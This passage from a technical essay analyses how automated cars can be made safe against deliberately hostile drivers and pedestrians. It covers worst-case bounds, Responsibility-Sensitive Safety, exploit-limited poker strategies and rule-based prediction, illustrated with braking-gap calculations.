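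$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le v\,\frac{d}{w} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le 2b\left(\frac{d}{w} - \rho\right)$$

With a response time of half a second, braking at 6 m/s² and a pedestrian who moves at 2 m/s, the limits are:

| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 2 m | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 1 m | None |

The car can now use the street, but it has to slow to 22 km/h whenever someone stands 2 m from its path, and it can't pass anyone who is 1 m away. These limits are also slightly too loose, because they assume the pedestrian walks straight across, and one who walked diagonally could still get in front of the car.

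Leung and colleagues combine the game with a probabilistic planner. The planner chooses a path using a model of human behavior, and a controller running 100 times a second follows that path as long as the car stays clear of the losing set. Near the edge of the set, the controller allows only movements that keep the car outside it. Several movements usually do, so the car can often stay close to its original plan.

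Researchers tested a worst-case constraint on a full-size automated car in a maneuver where two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance. According to the conference version of the paper, the automated car completed the swap even though the other car swerved into its path. A controller that switched to the most evasive movement available made the car swerve more violently and leave the road. This is encouraging evidence that a worst-case constraint need not disrupt ordinary driving, although the average speed was only about 8 m/s.

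Worst-case treatment also takes a lot of computation. The conference version describes the two cars with seven variables on a grid of about 10 million points, which took 16 hours to solve on an eight-core computer. The car only looks up the results while driving. But adding a second human driver with four more variables, at nine grid points each, would make the grid 6,561 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, the calculation would take about 12 years. The grid was already coarse, and Leung and colleagues suspect this contributed to a safety mismatch they observed. They also doubt that anyone can guarantee absolute safety on a crowded road.

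### How people adapt to cautious machines

Pedestrians and drivers learn how automated cars behave, and they have a reason to take advantage of a car that always yields. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyze who yields at crosswalks. He argued that pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity because automated cars will avoid risks, and that the resulting delays may discourage people from using the cars.

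Suppose that crossing immediately is worth 10 to a pedestrian and being hit costs 100,000. If 1 human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, stepping out has an expected cost of 100, so the pedestrian waits. If only 1 automated car in a million would fail to stop, the expected cost is 0.1, and the pedestrian goes. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (2023) that this kind of adaptation can make encounters more dangerous as well as slower. In their model, people and machines meet in pairs, and each side is either cooperative or aggressive throughout an encounter. Over many encounters, people shift toward whichever choice has brought them the higher reward. They ignore a small remaining risk of a crash because they can't estimate it from their own experience.

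The model assumes that being aggressive toward a machine that yields pays better than cooperating with it. If machines always yield, the share of people who cooperate therefore falls toward zero. Whether this raises the risk depends on the type of encounter:

| Typical example | Risk if both cooperate | Risk if the person is aggressive and the machine yields | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with stop signs | 0.078% | 0.109% | +40% |
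| Narrow road exposed to falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% | −9% |
| Ordinary lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | +26% |
| High-speed lane change | 0.057% | 0.044% | −23% |

Aggression lowers the risk in two of the four types, either because it more quickly settles who goes first or because slowing down to yield is itself dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues generated all of these figures by simulating two vehicles on a narrow road bordered by gravel, not by observing the four situations. When the human driver refuses to slow down, the automated car has to keep its safety distance by moving onto the gravel, where it might crash. The controller therefore guards against the worst the other driver can do but not against the danger of driving on gravel. A guarantee that covered both might have made the car stop on the pavement instead, in which case the aggressive driver would have delayed it without putting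 it in danger.

Zhang and colleagues propose that machines should sometimes refuse to yield, so that people no longer benefit from aggression. By their figures for the first type of encounter, a machine would have to be aggressive about 26% of the time. If everyone then cooperated with it, the risk would be about 0.086%, compared with 0.109% for a machine that always yields. This could work on impatient drivers, who lose time in a standoff. But it would not deter someone who wants a crash, and in about a quarter of encounters that person would meet a machine that ignores its own safety distance.

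The study had no human participants, so it shows what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes. But Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated. Pedestrians step in front of Waymo's cars, which also suggests that some people adapt. Cautious cars will probably lose time in this way, but it is much less certain that they will become more dangerous.

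### A worst case limited to reasonable behavior

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Mobileye model that supplied the earlier car-following formula, is a compromise intended to keep the proofs while avoiding most of these drawbacks. Its worst case includes only "reasonable" behavior by others. It guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it's impossible to guarantee the car will never be in one. A car can be sure of never being surrounded on a highway only by "staying in the parking lot", and once surrounded, it can't escape if the other cars close in.

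They take their idea of reasonable behavior from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the result as a contract among road users. Everyone must follow five principles, and may assume that others do too:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
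4. Be cautious where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For each driving situation, engineers turn these principles into a condition the car can check immediately and a response that will keep it safe if the condition holds. For car following, the condition is that the gap exceeds the safe distance, which is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's.

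*Slow Down, Move Over* proves this rule safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, so any doubt concerns the rule's assumptions. If the front driver brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_f, the subtracted term, v_f²/(2b_f), is too large. Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for the rear car's acceleration before it responds, 4 m/s² for its braking afterwards (b_r) and 8 m/s² for b_f. With both cars at 20 m/s, the required gap is 34 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the gap is 5 m too short.

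This violation doesn't have to cause a crash. In Hasuo's example, b_r is the hardest *comfortable* braking, and the rear car could still stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. Even if the front car stopped instantly, 7.6 m/s² would be enough, which many cars can manage on a dry road. The rule therefore gives some protection beyond what it guarantees, but only if designers set b_r well below what the car can do. If they raised b_r to 7.6 m/s² to save space, the required gap would shrink to 9 m and this extra protection would disappear.

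Hasuo notes that the proof also excludes bizarre events, such as a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly, because the car behind would not be responsible for the crash, as with a reckless cut-in. This reasoning is sound for assigning blame, but a hostile driver, unlike a comet, can choose to cut in exactly when the automated car has no room, and may not care about being blamed.

The fifth principle helps somewhat against people who break the rules. If another car fails to respond properly, the automated car must take evasive action when it can do so legally. To test a maneuver, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the other car will keep its current acceleration, or come to a stop if it is braking. This is a reasonable prediction for a distracted driver who drifts out of a lane. But a hostile driver can follow the car as it moves away, so this part of the model still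 depends on predicting behavior.

### The exchange over provably safe cars

In the LessWrong post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim (2024) used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to argue that proofs can be useful in the physical world. He proposed that engineers prove properties of the car's basic software, restrict its driving to what the safety rules allow, and use ordinary reliability analysis to bound the risk of sensor failures.

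Manheim accepts that a malicious driver could still hit such a car. He argues that safety among many independent agents means not causing harm, because no agent can guarantee that others won't cause any. If a safe system had to prevent all harm, he told his critics, the only safe AI would be "a universal dictator". People call a defensive driver safe even though someone else could crash into them, and they don't blame a driver who fails to stop where someone has removed the stop sign. The law deals with the attacker, who can be charged with attempted murder for using a car's caution to cause a crash, even without breaking any traffic rule. Insurance generally won't cover deliberate harm.

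Manheim's main critic, whom he addresses as Oliver, replied in the comments on the post that the theorem describes an "extremely simplified toy world". On a real road, the surface may be slippery, the software may misread the layout, or a pedestrian may not follow the rules. Oliver argued that advocates of provable safety need to justify the step from the simplified world to the real one. Manheim had written that cars following the rules would "only have accidents" if their sensors were wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and acts of God. He also pointed out that the original model covers pedestrians. On a residential street, for example, a car must always be able to stop at least 50 cm from them.

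The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected more generally. He argued that a car can act cautiously only if it can measure how uncertain its predictions are, and that nobody can guarantee it will detect situations unlike any it has encountered. His examples include toddlers, kangaroos and people using new kinds of personal transport. He concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it rules out the narrower aim of building cars that don't cause crashes. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed the post.

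Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, supported the project but questioned how far it could rely on the law. Fines and prison deter people who expect to be caught. If malicious people or AIs could release harmful AI agents anonymously, punishment would come too late or not at all, so infrastructure would have to withstand the attack itself. Another comment warned that malicious people and AIs would look for unfamiliar ways to exploit cars, and listed ten possible crimes, including murder for hire, extortion and blocking roads. Most of these involve taking control of the car rather than acting improbably in front of it. Manheim replied that verified hardware and software could keep a car from running after tampering, and that other systems should deal with crimes such as transporting explosives.

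Manheim is right that no car can be immune to every malicious driver, and a proof that a car won't cause crashes would still be valuable, but neither point justifies leaving out available protection. In the earlier braking example, a follower who keeps a gap of 21.1 m is safe from a leader who brakes at 9 m/s², whatever the leader intends. The law is also an uneven deterrent. The threat of prison does little to deter a driver who intends to die in the crash, and prosecutors charged the man accused of vandalizing Waymos in San Francisco but declined to charge the one in Denver.

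The critics' strongest point is that a promise not to cause crashes depends on what counts as a cause. One commenter imagined a car skidding on oil. A saboteur who poured the oil would clearly be at fault, but a truck might have spilled it by accident. If the road was icy instead, the city could have salted it earlier.

### Which collisions count against the car

Testers can judge an automated car's response without tracing every cause of a crash by asking whether a good driver would have avoided it. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated driving, uses the idea of a careful and competent driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated attacks. A collision counts against the automated car if a model of such a driver would have avoided it in the same encounter,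 even if the hostile driver was at fault.

They trained an adversary to cause collisions that meet this test, then judged the results with three different models of how a good driver brakes:

| Model of a good driver | Collisions that count against the car |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model (from the UN regulation) | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful-driver model | 79.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 97.1% |
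| All three | 73.8% |

Only 2.2% of the collisions were unavoidable under all three models. For the remaining 24%, whether the collision counts as avoidable depends on which model the assessor uses. These percentages don't measure how often real attacks are avoidable, because Xiao and colleagues trained the adversary to produce avoidable collisions. In simulations based on German roundabouts, where braking alone resolves fewer conflicts, only 57.5% of collisions were avoidable under the first model.

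This test helps find cars that respond badly to an attack, but it could overlook poor decisions made beforehand. Suppose a car follows at 10.5 m, as in the braking example, and the leader brakes at 9 m/s². A careful driver with the same starting gap, brakes and response time would also crash. An assessor who took the gap as given would excuse the car, even though it could have prevented the collision by leaving more room.

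## When and how to add a worst-case bound

Leaving more room has a downside in every encounter, but it prevents a deliberate crash only in the few where the other party wants one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the risk from those few encounters compares with the risk that the probabilistic guarantee already allows.

### The adversary share

Let α be the adversary share, meaning the fraction of encounters in which the other party is a deliberate adversary, and let s be the probability that such an adversary succeeds. If everyone else behaves as the model describes, the total risk per encounter is at most

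$$(1-\alpha)\,\delta + \alpha s$$

Since α is tiny, the first term is about δ, and adversaries account for most of the total once αs exceeds δ. Suppose δ is 10⁻⁸, roughly the level that Cheng and colleagues think safety-critical robots need. If 1 encounter in 10 million is hostile (α = 10⁻⁷) and half of the attacks succeed (s = 0.5), the total is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, six times the figure in the guarantee. A worst-case bound that stopped nine in ten of the successful attacks would lower the total by 75%, while a better behavioral model that cut δ to 10⁻⁹ would lower it by only 15%.

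The same adversaries hardly matter if the guarantee is weak. At δ = 0.001, ordinary people account for 20,000 times as much of the allowed risk as these adversaries do, so engineers should work on ordinary errors first.

In the braking example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and a hostile leader who brakes at 9 m/s² causes a crash at any gap below 21.1 m. If 1 braking event in 10 million is hostile, the two risks are:

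| Gap | Risk from ordinary leaders | Risk from hostile leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 17.5 m | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 m | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 21.1 m | 1 in a billion | None, if no leader can brake harder than 9 m/s² |

Ordinary leaders cause most of the risk until the gap reaches about 19 m. Beyond that, hostile leaders cause most of it, and about two more meters are enough to stop them. Those two meters also protect against errors in the model, because at 21.1 m the follower no longer depends on the figure of 1 in 80 million. That figure comes from the far tail of a normal distribution, where Cheng and colleagues found that predictions could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

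### When the share is unknown or changes

A company can estimate αs by counting deliberate crashes. The review of serious Waymo crashes found one that looked intentional in probably more than 100 million miles of driving. If the distance was 100 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 4 billion miles to one in 18 million.

Even an estimate this rough can be enough to decide whether to add a bound. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and s = 0.5, adversaries dominate once α exceeds 1 in 50 million. If the plausible values of α are all well above that threshold, or all well below it, the designer doesn't need a better estimate. If they fall on both sides, a bound with little downside, such as two extra meters, is still worth adding.

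A more serious problem is that α and s can rise together once someone finds an exploit. Suppose 1 encounter in 10 million is hostile but only 1% of attacks succeed, because few attackers know what to do. Then αs is 10⁻⁹, a tenth of δ. If a video shows a method that works 90% of the time, and ten times as many people try it, αs rises to 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 90 times δ. An incident count from the week before would have shown no problem. The designer should use the value αs could reach between an exploit becoming public and its repair.

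How far the share could rise depends on what attackers gain and risk. Each staged crash can bring in insurance money, so a reliable method might attract organized fraud. Braking hard in front of another car could injure the attacker, whereas placing a traffic cone carries almost no risk.

Severity also matters, because an attacker can time a crash to do the most damage. If deliberate crashes are on average ten times as harmful as accidental ones, adversaries account for most of the expected harm once αs exceeds a tenth of δ.

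The formula also leaves out timing, so a hundred crashes in one afternoon count the same as a hundred spread over ten years. Ordinary failures tend to be spread out, which gives a company time to learn from the early ones. An exploit that works on every copy of the software could cause many crashes before anyone responds. This is a good reason to add a worst-case bound at a lower α than the formula alone would indicate.

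### Weighing modeled loss against worst loss

A designer who has settled on a chance of attack can minimize a weighted sum of the loss that the model predicts and the loss that an adversary could cause. In the earlier example of two sites threatened by a storm or an adversary, let w be the chance that the next strike is deliberate. If site 1 gets x of the ten units of protection, and x is at least five, the weighted loss is

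$$(1-w)(90-8x) + w\,(10x) = 90(1-w) + (18w-8)\,x$$

When w is below 4/9, every extra unit on site 1 lowers this sum, so all ten should go there. When w is above 4/9, every extra unit raises it, and the best choice is an even split, because with fewer than five units site 1 becomes the adversary's better target and both losses rise. The best plan therefore switches abruptly at 4/9, so a designer who is unsure whether w is 40% or 50% doesn't know which plan to choose.

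Setting a limit on the worst loss avoids this problem. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) formally defines the task as finding one strategy whose result stays above one threshold against any adversary, and whose average result against a probabilistic model of the adversary exceeds a second, higher threshold. Bruyère and Filiot (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, recommend this approach for controllers that should perform well in everyday conditions and still meet a strict minimum in very bad ones. Suppose the defender of the two sites will accept a loss of at most 60. Site 1 can then have between four and six units, and six is best against the storm, with an expected loss of 42. The weighted sum would not single out this plan for any value of w.

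A limit seems better suited to cars, because setting one requires deciding which losses are tolerable but not estimating how often people attack. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors* (2024) has a similar aim. It starts from a planner that allows a small probability of collision in its predictions, and adds a way to handle unanticipated behavior. This addition requires a bounded set of positions that other road users could reach.

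In *Risk-aware motion planning for automated vehicle among human-driven cars*, Ge, Schürmann and colleagues use a caution level, c, to move gradually from the modeled average to the worst case. Their car minimizes its conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst 1 − c share of outcomes. This average equals the highest expected loss possible if each outcome can be up to 1/(1 − c) times as likely as the model predicts.

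At c = 0.9, a crash with a modeled probability of 0.001 counts as if its probability were 0.01. The factor 1/(1 − c) plays the same role as M, the earlier limit on how much likelier than modeled an action can be. The method protects well against a model that is wrong by a known factor, the purpose Ge and colleagues give for it, but like M, it protects poorly against someone who always picks the rare action.

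### An opponent who follows the model only some of the time

The poker strategies that Johanson and colleagues designed to limit losses to unfamiliar opponents also minimize a weighted sum. They call such a strategy a restricted Nash response. To compute it, they add a hidden chance event to the start of each hand. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise the opponent is free to do anything. The player doesn't know which has happened, so one strategy π has to serve for both. In the notation used earlier for exploitability, where *model* stands for the opponent's modeled behavior, the best strategy maximizes

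$$p\,u(\pi, \text{model}) + (1-p)\,\min_q u(\pi, q)$$

At p = 1 this strategy is the most profitable response to the model, and at p = 0 it is an equilibrium, which is the safest choice against an unknown opponent.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy at least as hard to exploit as the restricted response can win more from the modeled opponent. A strategy that did would do better when the opponent follows the model and at least as well when the opponent is free, so its weighted sum of the two results would be higher. That is impossible because the restricted response already has the highest possible sum.

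Their results show how much this protection reduced winnings in full games of Texas hold'em. They chose p separately for each target to keep exploitability at about 100 millibets per hand. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 are stronger programs than A60 and A80, and together won a 2006 competition.

| Target program | Best response: won from target | Best response: average against eight programs | Restricted response: won from target | Restricted response: average against eight programs |
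|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |

The restricted responses gave up 29% to 73% of the profit from their targets, but on average they made money while the best responses lost money. A program that played close to equilibrium averaged 56 against the same eight opponents. Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched among four restricted responses during a match. It won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition entrants that nobody had modeled, while a player that switched among best responses did poorly against them.

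The choice of p also limits how exploitable the strategy can be. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against anyone, so the restricted response must achieve a weighted sum at least that high. It follows that

$$\text{game-theoretic exploitability} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{gain against the model}$$

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* proves a version of this bound that allows for approximation errors. At p = 0.5, the exploitability can't exceed the gain, and in the paper's tests on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But if a designer set 1 − p to a realistic adversary share of 1 in 10 million, the bound would be about ten million times the gain, which gives no practical protection. Designers who want a firm limit on a car's worst loss would need to put much more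 weight on the free opponent than the incident record supports.

Restricted responses also need enough data. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, modeled an aggressive poker program from a limited number of hands. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. In any situation with no observations, the model had the opponent call by default, and the response was optimized to exploit those calls. Their remedy, the data biased response, sets p separately for each situation according to how much confidence the data support, so that where there are few observations, the opponent is mostly free to depart from the model.

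This would suit a car in an unfamiliar situation, such as an unusual junction. It would help less in ordinary car following, where millions of recordings justify high confidence in the model but show only how ordinary lead drivers brake.

### Later versions for larger games and unknown opponents

Games such as full-scale poker are too large to solve completely, so programs look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, observe that earlier methods assumed perfect play after that point, so they missed mistakes that the opponent would make later. Their method assumes that the opponent keeps following the model beyond the search limit. They tested it in a tiny version of Battleship, against an opponent who always shot at the top-left corner last. Searching one or two moves ahead, the earlier method won 25% of games and the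 new one won them all. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, the new method increased winnings from 1 to 4.2, but against random opponents it increased them by only about 2%.

Milec and colleagues also point out that this approach needs no information about the adversary's preferences, because it assumes the free opponent tries to minimize the player's payoff. Adversarial risk analysis, by contrast, needs an estimate of what the attacker wants.

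Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, don't rely on p to keep a strategy safe. Their poker player works as follows:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation.
2. Treat a habit as real only when the data clearly separate it from equilibrium play.
3. Compute a restricted response to those habits for some value of p.
4. Calculate exactly how much the most damaging opponent could win from that response.
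5. Play the response only if this loss is within a fixed budget. Otherwise, reduce p and try again.

The calculation in step 4 doesn't use the opponent model, so a mistake in the model can reduce winnings but can't push the expected loss beyond the budget. Across 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, the player gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand, and its worst possible loss never exceeded the budget of 0.15. A player that knew each opponent's strategy and fully exploited it gained 1.169. Another player, which used the same model but chose at random between a best response and an equilibrium strategy, gained 0.227, but a skilled opponent could have won 2.04 per hand from it.

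Li and Huang also tested an opponent who showed an obvious weakness and then punished the player for exploiting it. This opponent resembles the pedestrian who walks normally until a robot relies on its model. The player lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

This caution slows learning. The player needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. Requiring strong evidence before relaxing a safety margin seems right, but a car that meets most drivers only once would rarely have enough evidence about any of them.

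A poker player can also tolerate a small loss on every hand, whereas a small budget may buy very little in traffic. In the braking example, the worst loss depends on how fast the follower hits a leader who brakes at 9 m/s²:

| Gap | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 10.5 m | 8.7 m/s |
| 13.3 m | 9.7 m/s |
| 17.5 m | 6.6 m/s |
| 21.1 m | No impact |

Widening the gap from 10.5 to 13.3 m makes this crash slightly worse, because the leader has longer to slow down before the follower hits it. Most of the benefit comes from the last few meters, so a designer who wants to guard against hard braking should usually use the full bound.

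### Assuming lawful behavior until someone breaks a rule

A bound that covered everything other drivers could physically do would make many roads unusable. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) remarks that if all the surrounding drivers in dense traffic wanted to hit an automated car, it would probably have a collision every few seconds. One response is to assume that each person obeys traffic law until they are seen breaking it.

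*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes a program that predicts every position another road user could reach without breaking a list of constraints. Some constraints are physical, such as a maximum acceleration or braking rate of 8 m/s² for motor vehicles. The legal constraints are that vehicles don't reverse, don't enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic, and don't exceed the speed limit by more than 20%. The automated car then plans a path that avoids all the predicted positions.

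If a road user violates a constraint, the program changes it for that road user only. It drops yes-or-no rules, such as the ban on reversing, and raises numerical limits to slightly above the observed value, so a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² gets a new limit of 9.5 m/s². According to *SPOT*, CommonRoad's web page for this prediction tool, the predicted area then grows, which leaves the automated car less room to drive in.

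People seem to drive in much the same way. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models human drivers as expecting others to keep to their lanes and yield when they should. Once another driver breaks such a norm, the model stops using norms to narrow its predictions about that driver.

Koschi and Althoff tested their predictions during four drives on a 17 km route near Munich. The program had to raise the acceleration limit for only 0.03% of motor vehicles but for 6.9% of pedestrians, and it dropped the assumption that cyclists stay on permitted roads for 31% of them. Most of these apparent violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map. Drivers therefore seem to exceed the limits rarely, but a car using the method would often become more cautious unnecessarily. A prankster might exploit this caution by harmlessly breaking a rule nearby to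 make the car stop.

The method can't prevent harm from a first violation at close range, because the car keeps its assumption until it observes someone breaking it. In the braking example, a follower that assumes a limit of 8 m/s² needs a gap of 18.3 m. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the program raises the limit to 9.5 and the required gap becomes 22.3 m, but the cars are already too close. The follower brakes as hard as it can after half a second and still hits the leader at 5.8 m/s (21 km/h). If the leader had braked that hard earlier without causing a crash, the follower would have left a 22.3 m gap before the second time and avoided the collision.

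Other first violations leave even less time. If two cars are 20 m apart and approaching each other in neighboring lanes at 20 m/s each, a driver who steers across the line can cause a crash in about half a second, before the other car has begun to respond. Dropping the assumption that drivers stay in their lanes, in advance and for everyone, would mean avoiding every road without a barrier between opposing traffic.

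*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a neural network that a car could use to estimate whether a road user is about to break a rule. This should help with drivers who approach a red light too fast, but it can't predict a violation by an adversary who behaves normally until the last moment.

Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that absolute safety isn't possible. They aim for legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident while others may do anything that traffic rules allow. They suggest that the car always keep a fail-safe path ready and try to reduce the damage if a collision becomes inevitable. They also argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, which is fair provided that passengers and regulators can see what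 the assumptions leave out.

### Writing down a combined guarantee

*SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions and a program checks them, guarantees that the car won't collide as long as others' actions fit the assumed traffic rules and modeling assumptions. This is accurate, but readers have to work through the assumptions to find out whether it covers a hostile driver. A clearer statement would give the probability bound and the people it applies to, the actions the car can withstand whatever the motive, and the actions that neither guarantee covers.

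For the braking example, assume that both cars start at 20 m/s on a straight, dry road, and that the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second. The guarantee for two possible gaps would then be:

| Part of the guarantee | Gap of 17.5 m | Gap of 21.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who brake as the behavioral model describes | At most 1 braking event in a million ends in a collision | At most 1 in a billion |
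| Any leader, whatever the motive | No collision if the leader brakes at up to 7.7 m/s² | No collision if the leader brakes at up to 9 m/s² |
| Not covered | Deliberate braking above 7.7 m/s² | Deliberate braking above 9 m/s², for instance with upgraded brakes |
| Also not covered | A leader who reverses, a car that cuts into the gap, a slippery road | The same |

The table shows the weakness of the smaller gap. A leader whose car can brake at 9 m/s² can deliberately exceed 7.7 m/s², and the probability bound doesn't apply to that person. A manufacturer that chose 17.5 m should therefore add its estimate of the adversary share, with the date and the evidence for it. At 1 hostile braking event in 10 million, the total risk would be about 1.1 in a million, which might be acceptable. If the share rose to 1 in 100,000, the total would be 11 in a million, and the manufacturer would have good reason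 to widen the gap.

At 21.1 m, a rise in the number of hostile drivers doesn't increase the risk from braking within the stated limit. But those drivers may turn to actions the guarantee excludes, such as reversing or cutting in. The manufacturer still needs to count each excluded kind of attack and decide whether any has become common enough to need its own bound.
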